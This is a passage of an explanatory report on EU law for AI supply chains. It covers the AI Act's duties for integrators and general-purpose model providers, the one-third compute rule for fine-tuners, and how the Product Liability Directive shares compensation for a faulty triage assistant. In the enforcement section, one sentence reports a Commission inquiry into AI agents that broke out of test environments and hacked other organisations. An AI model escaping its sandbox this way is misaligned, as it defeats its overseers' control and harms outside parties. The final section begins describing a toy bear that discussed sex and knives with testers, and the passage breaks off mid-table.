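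The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document for public bodies that buy AI systems. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that the clauses are not binding. A public hospital could use them in its contract with the integrator, but they don't cover the integrator's contract with its model supplier, which is harder to negotiate.

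### What the patient can do under the Act

The AI Act gives the patient no right to damages from anyone. A regulator could fine the integrator for having no agreement with its API provider, but the patient who waited four hours would receive none of the money.

The patient can complain to the authority that supervises the system. The remedies reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* also include a right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This explanation could reveal that the clinic used an assistant. The documents that companies exchange under Article 25 may help in a later lawsuit, because they could show that the API provider warned the integrator about unusual heart attacks, or that it knew about the problem and did not warn the integrator.

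To get compensation, the patient has to rely on national negligence law or the EU's rules on defective products. A court might treat a breach of the AI Act as evidence of carelessness. The patient would still have to show that the breach caused the harm, because a missing agreement does not by itself delay anyone's treatment.

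## The EU rules for general-purpose models and for those who fine-tune them

The triage integrator can rely on Article 25 only because emergency triage is a high-risk use. A company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model usually cannot rely on it. A separate chapter of the AI Act applies in both cases because it places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever customers build with it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

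The main guide to these rules is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Which models and companies the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks, which is hard to measure. The Commission therefore looks at training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate either language or text-prompted images or video. A large model that can only transcribe speech does not count. Shortly before the duties began, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the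 compute threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

"Provider" means the same for models as for AI systems. A company can supply its model through an API, a download or a cloud service. A website such as Hugging Face does not become the provider of a model by hosting it.

A developer outside the EU can avoid these duties by clearly prohibiting use of its model in the EU. If an integrator gets the model abroad and still builds it into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats the integrator as the model's provider. In version B, the triage company would then have to document a training run it had no part in. It should check for such a prohibition before downloading the model.

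### What Article 53 gives to the integrator

| Duty of the model provider | Who receives the information | Does it apply to open-source models? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test methods and results (Article 53(1)(a)) | The AI Office, on request | Only if they pose systemic risk |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Article 53(1)(b)) | Integrators | Only if they pose systemic risk |
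| A policy for complying with copyright law (Article 53(1)(c)) | Nobody automatically | Yes |
| A summary of the training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | The public | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security (Article 55) | Mainly the AI Office | Only if they pose systemic risk |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must make the information for integrators available without waiting for a request. This information covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and the infrastructure and tools needed to integrate it. It also covers the type and origin of the training and test data and how the provider selected them. The provider must keep both sets of documents up to date throughout the model's life.

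The documentation for the AI Office includes the test results, but the FAQ's list for integrators does not. In version A, the triage company would learn what sort of data the API provider used for testing but might not learn how often the model missed unusual heart attacks. It could argue that it needs this figure because the information given to integrators must help them understand the model's limitations. The new wording of Article 25 supports that argument for high-risk systems, but the maker of a companion chatbot would have to rely on Article 53 alone.

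Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes how an integrator would base its own risk assessment on these documents and then write documentation for the finished product. The deployer relies on the integrator's documentation, so an omission by the model provider can reach the clinic unnoticed.

Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code includes a Model Documentation form, which signatories promise to update when the model changes. The law firm Orrick adds in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the form should include information about modified or fine-tuned models. The Commission will mostly check whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Providers that don't sign have to explain how they comply and may get more requests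 for information.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish about their main models. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had changed many of the criteria and added new companies. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher, mostly because they published more on matters such as usage policies. The scores do not measure compliance, because a provider can send its Article 53 documents to customers without publishing them, and the researchers collected their data around the time the duties began.

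### Extra duties for the most powerful models

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could affect the EU market or the public on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

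The provider must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model and its servers against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

These duties are mainly about dangers to society, so they do not require the provider to check how well its model ranks emergency patients. The rule on reporting incidents is broader and, under the guidelines, covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a harm on the Act's general list, which includes death. If a triage assistant contributes to a death because the model inside it malfunctioned, the API provider may have to report the death, but it can do so only if someone tells it what happened at the clinic.

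### Where the open-source exemption stops

Publishers of open-source models do not have to write the documentation for the AI Office or for integrators, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. The EU exempts them because open models help research and business, and anyone can examine them. Publishers must still have a copyright policy and summarise the model's training content, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

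Many open-weight models will not qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with many users to get a separate one. A publisher also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and makes people pay or see advertisements to use it. It can sell optional support and keep the exemption.

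Restrictions on harmful uses are harder to classify. Under the guidelines, a licence must generally permit any use, but it may include proportionate limits where a use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. If a publisher released a large new model under Stable Diffusion's licence, the ban on exploiting children would probably be acceptable, but the ban on giving medical advice would be harder to justify because it also rules out fairly harmless uses. If the publisher lost its exemption because of that ban, it would have to write documentation for integrators, some of whom might be breaking its licence.

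The triage company in version B would still get some information from an exempt publisher. To qualify for the exemption, the publisher must make public the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, including at least its capabilities and limitations. An exempt publisher could therefore tell the public much of what a commercial provider tells its customers. But the exemption applies only to the model rules, and Article 25 still requires a written agreement between the two companies if the assistant is high-risk.

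### The one-third rule for fine-tuners

Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act has no test for when it does. Under the Commission's guidelines, the fine-tuner becomes a model provider only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

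A common formula estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

Suppose the model in version B has 70 billion parameters and its publisher trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The triage company then fine-tunes it on 500 million tokens of hospital records.

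| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| The company's fine-tuning | 500 million | 2.1 × 10^20 |

The company is below the threshold by a factor of ten thousand. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the rule effectively compares the amount of text used for fine-tuning with the amount used to train the original model. If each emergency record were 500 tokens long, the company would need ten billion records to reach the threshold. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and that the rule is mainly for the future.

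Fine-tuners often don't know how much compute it took to train the original model. Wan and colleagues found that training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about. AI21 Labs, for example, published a figure in 2024 but not in 2025. Article 53 does not clearly require providers to tell fine-tuners, because the FAQ lists computing resources among the information for the AI Office but not for integrators.

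The guidelines therefore set fallback thresholds for a fine-tuner that cannot find out or estimate the original compute. These are one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other. In the example, the fallback would be 63 times lower than the real threshold. The triage company would still be far below it, but a firm that trained the same model on 80 billion tokens would exceed it, and could therefore become a model provider because the publisher had not disclosed the original compute.

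A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too, and the fine-tuner also takes on the Article 55 duties.

Orrick points out that the guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. The original developer's own fine-tuning never counts as creating a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). This matters in version A if the triage company fine-tunes the rented model through the API, because the company chooses the data but the API provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be important in deciding which of the two modified the model.

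The Commission does not appear to have revised the rule as of December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models but describes the same 10^23 criterion, so it probably refers to the 2025 text.

### Why a cheap fine-tune can matter

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changed. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites research showing that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly, and can make it less safe. The paper concludes that regulators can't assume a modification is minor just because the dataset is small.

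The Commission's justification for the threshold is weak on this point. The Commission argues that the fine-tuner should assess how a modification above the threshold changes the model's systemic risk, because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee that change. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but if those have unexpected effects, the provider may not foresee them either.

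An integrator can change a model's behavior without using any training compute, by giving it new standing instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents that it searches before answering. Either change can make a product more dangerous.

In the triage example, other rules partly make up for this. The company is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must test and document the finished assistant however little compute it used. The one-third rule leaves a larger gap where the product is not high-risk, or where a fine-tuner sells only a model. For example, a small firm could fine-tune an open-weight model to sound more affectionate and sell it to makers of companion apps. The firm would probably have no duties under Article 53, even if the fine-tuning had also made the model worse at responding to users in distress.

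### Nobody may be responsible for updating the documents

Orrick identifies a related gap in the Act and the guidelines, which don't specify who must update the model's documentation if a fine-tuner stays below the threshold. The next company in the chain may then receive documentation that accurately describes the original model but not the fine-tuned version, which can have different biases and risks.

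Orrick thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible, even though it did not make the change. The exception would be a fine-tuner that markets the modified model under its own name. But the Act does not require fine-tuners to tell the original provider what they did. Orrick therefore advises providers to write contracts that require customers to report any fine-tuning, allow the provider to audit them, restrict some modifications and make the customer cover any resulting fines.

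This could work for an API provider, which can refuse to serve customers who don't agree. But it would turn a public duty into a matter of private negotiation, and the stronger party would usually decide who pays. It would be harder for an open-weight publisher, which may lose the open-source exemption if it adds such conditions to its licence. If the publisher is exempt, it had no duty to write the original documentation.

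Making the original provider responsible for every offshoot of its model would be unreasonable anyway, since it doesn't know what the fine-tuners changed.

### Alternatives to counting operations

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold but adding a structured review of what could go wrong, an approach they call "compute and consequence scanning". A fine-tuner would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or the review showed that its modification created major risks. They were responding to the Commission's draft guidelines, and the final version kept the one-third threshold.

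Under their test, fine-tuning a model on well-chosen industrial data would not normally make a company a provider, but fine-tuning it on hate speech would. The review would also cover changes made without training. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not count, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files probably would.

The test is less predictable than these examples suggest. Hacker and Holweg discuss an assistant that gives factory workers wrong and potentially fatal instructions because it consults an outdated manual. They would not treat the company as a model provider, because tests of the model would not reveal an error in the manual, and would leave the case to negligence law and the high-risk rules. By contrast, a company would become a provider if it fine-tuned a model on news reports and the model then falsely accused somebody of a crime. These distinctions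 are sensible, but a small company might not arrive at them by itself, and it would have an incentive to conclude that its own modification posed no major risk.

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, starts from liability and argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration", because the fine-tuner changes what the model will do, how risky it is and which uses it suits. The proposal has five parts:

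- Liability depends on how much control the fine-tuner had.
- The fine-tuner's duty of care lasts through the whole fine-tuning process and changes with it.
- Separate rules deal with liability for the data.
- An objective test decides whether the fine-tuner should have foreseen new capabilities.
- The fine-tuner must disclose risks and keep records.

The duty to disclose and keep records would close much of the gap that Orrick describes, because it would apply no matter how little compute the fine-tuner used. The triage company would have to tell the clinics what it changed, and a court could later request the records. Liability based on control is still hard to apply where training has merged two companies' work, and Zhang lists compounded bias among the typical risks of fine-tuning.

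There is still a good case for a clear numerical threshold. A company can calculate its compute before it starts training, but it must test the model afterwards to learn how its behaviour changed. If every fine-tune counted as significant until its maker proved otherwise, thousands of small firms would need tests that they lack the staff to run. Many would use the unmodified model instead, which might be less safe for their purpose. The guidelines also allow some flexibility, because compute is only an indicator of whether the model changed significantly, which remains the legal question. The Commission weakened this point in its FAQ by describing the threshold as though it were decisive.

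Staying below the threshold doesn't protect a fine-tuner from claims for damages either, because the guidelines do not apply to liability law.

The threshold seems reasonable for deciding who must take on a model provider's full duties, but it is a bad way to decide who must tell the next company about a change. Anyone who passes on a fine-tuned model could write a page listing the base model, the new data, the purpose of the training and the tests they ran. This would take a small firm an afternoon and give an integrator much of what it needs to start its own testing. Teichmann also wants further guidance on fine-tuners, perhaps based on how far the model's behaviour changed or whether its new use is high-risk.

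### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces these rules through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is the same as for a large company that breaches Article 25. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an integrator using an older model may have to wait for the model's documents.

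An integrator can also complain to the AI Office that a model provider has broken the rules. Without suing, the triage company in version A could therefore seek the information it should have received. But the company may hesitate to report a supplier that its whole product depends on.

The Commission does not appear to have publicly used its new powers over documentation for downstream companies. Its best-known inquiry concerns AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission has sent both companies requests for information and is assessing their replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened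 during testing. Even a fine in that case would do little to clarify what an API provider owes its customers.

Under draft procedural rules from October 2026, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). If the draft becomes law, a provider that fails to document its model in 2026 could still face a fine in the 2030s.

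## The EU Product Liability Directive: compensation when one component is defective

People injured by an AI product get nothing from the AI Act's fines, so their best claim in the EU will often come under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. An injured person can claim from both the product's manufacturer and the manufacturer of the defective component.

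The directive covers products that first reach the EU market, or first go into use there, on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording left out products marketed on 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it to include them. Products that reached the market or went into use before that date stay under the 1985 law, which doesn't mention software.

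### Rented models as components

Recital 13 treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on someone else's servers, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An American patient would have to argue this point, as the *Garcia* case showed.

A component is any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it. It includes a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. In version A of the triage example, the assistant can't rank anyone without the API provider's model, so the provider gains little by calling the model a service.

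A better argument for both companies is that information is not a product. The directive doesn't apply to the content of an e-book, for example, so they could say that "not urgent" was just bad information. But the assistant is software that produced the rating by running, and according to recital 13, software can cause damage this way. The argument might work better for a general chatbot that repeats bad medical advice from a website.

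### Whom the patient can sue

Suppose the assistant and the model inside it both reach the market in 2027. The assistant rates the patient's heart attack "not urgent", and the patient suffers permanent heart damage and can no longer work. A court puts the loss at €900,000.

Article 8 makes the integrator liable as the manufacturer of the assistant, even if the fault lay entirely in the model, because the integrator chose to build that model into its product. The API provider is also liable if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. The provider is probably not liable for only helping the integrator combine sound parts badly, because the directive has no equivalent of the American rule on substantial participation.

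If the API provider is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that the provider has appointed in writing to carry out specified tasks. The AI Act requires many foreign model providers to appoint a representative, who may then also be liable for the model.

The clinic only used the assistant, so the patient would have to sue the clinic for negligence. A hospital that put its own brand on the assistant, or developed a triage tool for its own use, would count as a manufacturer.

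The assistant also needs rented servers to work, so a cloud host might count as supplying a component. But servers that ran the model correctly were not defective, so the host is less likely to be liable under the directive than under Judge Conway's reasoning in *Garcia*.

### Whether the assistant was defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large can expect, given how the company presented the product, its foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after sale. A company that tested its product carefully can still be liable.

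If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is in the directive's example, the court also considers any failure to prevent it. A triage assistant is partly comparable, because clinics buy it so that urgent patients don't wait. But experienced nurses also miss unusual heart attacks, so one wrong rating is weak evidence of a defect. The patient would have a much stronger case if the assistant missed such patients more often than a competent nurse does. The directive sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't say whether courts should compare the assistant with a nurse, a rival product or its own advertising.

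Warnings will not help the integrator much, because under recital 31 a notice telling nurses to use their own judgment cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The integrator can't blame the model's unpredictability either, since a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable under recital 32. However, releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

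To win against the API provider, the patient must also show that the model was defective. This is difficult, as it is in American law, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

### What the companies must disclose

Article 9 helps the patient get evidence, most of which the companies hold. Once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Clinic records showing the symptoms, the rating and the wait might be enough. The patient could then ask for that night's logs, the model version, the results of tests on heart attacks and reports of similar mistakes at other clinics.

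The court must limit its disclosure order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents. It can also require a company to present technical evidence in a form that people can understand. Under Recital 42, the evidence includes documents that the company would have to compile specially, though national rules may differ. According to the law firm Covington, Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order such new documents, whereas Finland's covers only existing evidence and rules out fines for companies that refuse to present it.

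Article 9's disclosure rules apply only to the parties to the case, and disclosure by anyone else depends on national law. If the patient sues only the integrator, they may be unable to obtain the API provider's test results. That is a good reason to sue both companies, even if the integrator could pay the whole sum.

Companies may also find it harder to keep their tests confidential than Workday did in California. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many EU countries do not protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers.

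### Presumptions that help the patient

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier by requiring the court to presume some of these facts, unless the defendant disproves them:

- The product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it owes.
- The product was defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this sort of harm.
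- The product was defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- The defect caused the damage if damage of that kind typically results from such a defect.
- The product was defective, or the defect caused the damage, if proof would be excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely.

A believable but wrong urgency rating probably isn't an obvious malfunction in the way that an exploding glass bottle is. The presumption about safety rules will become more useful in December 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk rules should start to apply to emergency triage. An assistant that does not keep the logs required by law would then be presumed defective. A patient injured before that date would need to find a breach of some other safety law, such as the rules on medical devices.

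The last presumption may be the most important for AI. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a reason why a case may be too complex to prove in the usual way. The patient can show that explaining the system would be too difficult without having to explain how it works. If an expert entered fifty descriptions of unusual heart attacks and the assistant called half of them "not urgent", a court could well find a defect likely. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. It is unclear whether the directive permits this.

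The integrator could still win by showing that the damage was already irreversible when the patient arrived. Proving that the nurse should have noticed the mistake would not reduce the award, because under Article 13 a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what a manufacturer owes. The award can be reduced only if the patient, or someone for whom the patient is responsible, was at fault.

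### The API provider's defence

The API provider's most useful defence is Article 11(1)(f). A component maker is not liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design, or to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. Either ground could describe the integrator's prompt and both lead to the same defence, but the prompt fits better as part of the assistant's design because the integrator addresses it to the model, not to the company that made the model.

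Suppose the integrator prompted the model to answer "urgent" only when the nurse's notes mention chest pain. Some people have heart attacks without chest pain, so the prompt is dangerous, and the API provider has a good defence. But if the model misses these patients under any sensible prompt, the defence fails.

A case is harder to decide when the model is weak on unusual heart attacks and the integrator's demand for one-word answers makes that weakness worse. Article 11 leaves open whether the API provider's defence works when the integrator's design was only part of the cause. Because the API provider has the burden of proof and the directive aims to protect injured people, a court would probably hold both companies liable and let them argue about their shares afterwards.

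The API provider may also argue that its usage policy rules out medical use, so the integrator made a design mistake by choosing an unsuitable model. This argument is strong if the integrator hid what it was building, but much weaker if the provider's sales staff knew about the clinics.

Another possible defence is development risk, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company gains nothing by neglecting its own tests. If the company can still update its model after launch, knowledge that emerges during that time also counts. Testing a model on known types of heart attack is well within current knowledge, so the defence should fail here. It might succeed for a new kind of failure that no researcher had thought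 to look for.

### Who ends up paying the €900,000

If the court finds both companies liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. The patient can collect the full €900,000 from either company, or part from each, but no more than that in total. Under Article 14, a company that has paid can seek recourse from the other.

National law decides how the companies share the compensation. The German government's bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), bases the shares on the circumstances, especially on who mainly caused the damage. Suppose a court assigns two thirds to the API provider, whose model missed the heart attack, and one third to the integrator, which never tested for such cases.

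| Situation | Integrator bears | API provider bears | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | €300,000 | €600,000 | €900,000 |
| The integrator pays first, and a valid contract cap limits its recourse to €50,000 | €850,000 | €50,000 | €900,000 |
| The integrator is bankrupt and uninsured | Little or nothing | Up to €900,000 | €900,000 |
| The API provider proves that the integrator's design was at fault | €900,000 | Nothing | €900,000 |
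| The API provider proves this, and the integrator is bankrupt and uninsured | Little or nothing | Nothing | Little or nothing |

Joint liability moves the risk of one company's bankruptcy from the patient to the other company. This is harsh on an API provider that was responsible for only part of the damage, but the provider can choose its customers and ask them to carry insurance, while the patient can do neither. In the last row, the patient would still have a negligence claim against the clinic. The directive also allows member states to compensate victims from national schemes when the liable companies are insolvent, but doesn't require them to.

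The integrator may find it harder to recover money from the model's supplier than the patient does to win against the integrator. The patient can win using a presumption, but the directive leaves claims between companies to national law and does not clearly extend its presumptions or disclosure rules to these disputes. An integrator could lose to the patient because a defect was likely, and then fail to prove to another court that the defect was in the model. The documents that suppliers owe the integrator under Article 25 of the AI Act could be worth a great deal of money as evidence.

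Article 12(2) makes an exception for small software suppliers. A manufacturer has no recourse against a micro or small enterprise that supplied a defective software component if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. The size test includes the supplier's linked and partner companies and applies at the time the supplier put the component on the market. The exception can help a small fine-tuner that sells a model to a large medical software company, but not the triage integrator, which is a small company with a much larger supplier.

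### Why contracts cannot limit the patient's claim

Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person. Caps and disclaimers between businesses only affect how they share the cost of compensation. Even a consent form in which the patient accepted the risks of AI triage would not defeat the claim.

Without this rule, companies would put a disclaimer in every product's terms, and strict liability would soon have little effect. The patient also has no say in the API contract and probably doesn't know it exists. The directive also ends national ceilings on compensation for personal injury, as Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out, and the old €500 threshold for property damage.

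### If the weights are open and non-commercial

Suppose the integrator instead downloads the model from a university that publishes the weights for research and earns nothing from them. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the patient can't claim from the university under the directive. The integrator remains liable for defects in the model (recital 15). It would owe the whole €900,000 and could not recover any of it from the university under the directive.

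A model released for free can still count as commercial. The directive covers free products that a company supplies in the course of business, and its recitals give sponsoring campaigns as an example. Software supplied in exchange for personal data is also commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The exemption for non-commercial open-source software covers non-profit organisations in principle, and uploading software to an open repository is not commercial in itself.

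Many of the best-known open-weight models come from companies that also sell hosting or API access. A patient could argue that such a company publishes weights to attract customers, much as a sponsor gives away samples. The company would reply that it doesn't charge for the download and often doesn't know who uses it. The patient seems to have the better argument where the company promotes the free model alongside its paid service, but the directive doesn't mention model weights and no court has ruled on the question. In a case like Stable Diffusion's, CompVis could probably rely on the exemption, but Stability probably could not for the versions it released.

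The licence matters less under the Directive than under the AI Act. A ban on medical use might mean that a model does not count as open-source, but a university with no commercial activity has a separate defence because it has not placed the model on the market.

### If the integrator has substantially modified the model

In version B, the integrator fine-tunes the model on emergency records. Under Article 8(2), a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety law determines whether a change is substantial. If it sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

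The triage company's fine-tuning could be substantial under this test if it made the model less likely to answer "urgent". The amount of computing power it used, which was far below the Commission's one-third threshold, does not matter here.

The patient's position hardly changes, since the integrator was already liable for the whole assistant. The modification matters more to the original developer, which can argue that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. The developer loses that defence if the modification was within its control, which includes changes it authorised. An API provider that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers has almost certainly authorised it.

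It is less clear whether a commercial publisher of open weights consents to later changes to its model. Its licence expressly permits modification, which goes further than making it possible. But if every open licence counted as consent, publishers would be liable for faults that strangers added years later, so courts will probably look for a closer connection between the publisher and the modification.

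Under Article 11(1)(g), a modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. For example, a garage that replaces a car's brakes can prove that its work did not affect the airbags. A fine-tuner usually can't point to an unaffected part, because fine-tuning can change behaviour throughout a model. Showing that the original model makes the same mistake might help, but a court would have to accept that this meets a test written for products with separate parts.

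### If an update after the sale caused the fault

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence where software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, caused the defect. If the API provider in version A releases an update that makes the model worse at recognising heart attacks, the provider is liable for the resulting harm.

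The integrator is probably liable too, even if it knew nothing about the update. A component or update is within the integrator's control if the integrator consented to another company supplying it. Accepting automatic updates in an API contract counts as consent. The directive gives the example of a television sold with another company's video app, where both companies are liable if the app later becomes defective. If the contract fixed one version and the API provider replaced it anyway, the integrator has a better argument against liability, but it still presented the model as part of its own product.

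An integrator can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep its product safe. Recital 51 protects the integrator if it offered a security update and the owner did not install it. According to A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law*, the German draft allows a court to treat a failure to install safety updates as the injured person's own fault. That makes sense for somebody who ignores updates on a home device, but a patient has no control over the clinic's software.

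Updates can also bring old products under the new law. If the integrator launched the assistant in November 2026, the 1985 rules would apply at first. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change, even if the change came through an update or the system's continuous learning. A small bug fix would not have this effect. A new assistant that contains an older model may lead to disputes, because the API provider could argue that the 1985 law governs its part of the claim.

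### Which harms the directive covers

Only human beings can claim compensation, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6. The table applies that list to the triage example and to harms like those in the earlier cases, as if they had happened in the EU after the directive took effect.

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Heart damage after a wrong triage rating | Yes, including lost income and medical costs |
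| Psychological illness caused by a chatbot | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Private photographs deleted by a faulty AI tool | Yes, if restoring them costs money or the loss is otherwise material |
| A clinic's corrupted patient records | No, because the clinic uses the data professionally |
| An overpriced air ticket, as in *Moffatt* | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Rejection by biased hiring software, as Mobley alleges | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
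| A fake nude picture | Not for the invasion of privacy, but possibly for a resulting psychological illness |

The directive covers damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, so part of the €900,000 might be available in one country but not in another.

The directive excludes financial loss, which leaves a large gap for AI agents that spend or invest money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. The directive does not prevent claims under contract, negligence or discrimination law, but victims have to pursue them without its presumptions. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) adds that the EU has withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive.

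### National laws in December 2026

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Northern Ireland has to implement it too, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Reed Smith reported in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing it. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

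Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a law in October that applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria will almost certainly be late. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national law until parliament acts. Courts must still interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient might also have a claim against the state for failing to implement the directive on time.

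National laws will also differ on the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer when no expert could have discovered the defect. Article 18 lets countries keep existing rules that deny this defence, or remove it for particular kinds of products if the public interest justifies it. Finland's draft continues to exclude the defence altogether. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, and Covington lists eight other countries that are keeping it, some with exceptions. If the triage model had such a defect, a Finnish patient could still receive the €900,000, while a German patient would have to try another kind of claim.

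The rule on waiving recourse against small software suppliers affects only the companies' claims against each other. Covington reported in August that the German and Slovak draft laws leave it out. The German government considers it unnecessary because companies can already agree to such a waiver under ordinary contract law. If so, a waiver would still protect a small German fine-tuner, but larger suppliers could probably ask their customers for one too.

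## The Kumma teddy bear: what API contracts allow, exclude and enforce

No contract can reduce what the triage patient may claim, but a contract can decide which company pays. For a product built on a rented model, that contract is usually the API provider's standard terms. These terms also limit what customers may build and let the provider cut off those who break the rules. In November 2025, OpenAI cut off a toymaker whose teddy bear had discussed sex with researchers and told them where to find knives.

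### What the bear said

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy, a Singapore-based company. A speaker inside the bear sends the child's words over the internet to a language model and reads out the reply. FoloToy is the integrator. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could use a website to switch to another company's model.

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the bear by the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. The researchers asked Kumma and two other talking toys about dangerous objects, drugs, violence and sex. Some conversations were short, and others lasted ten minutes to an hour.

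| Topic | Model | What Kumma did |
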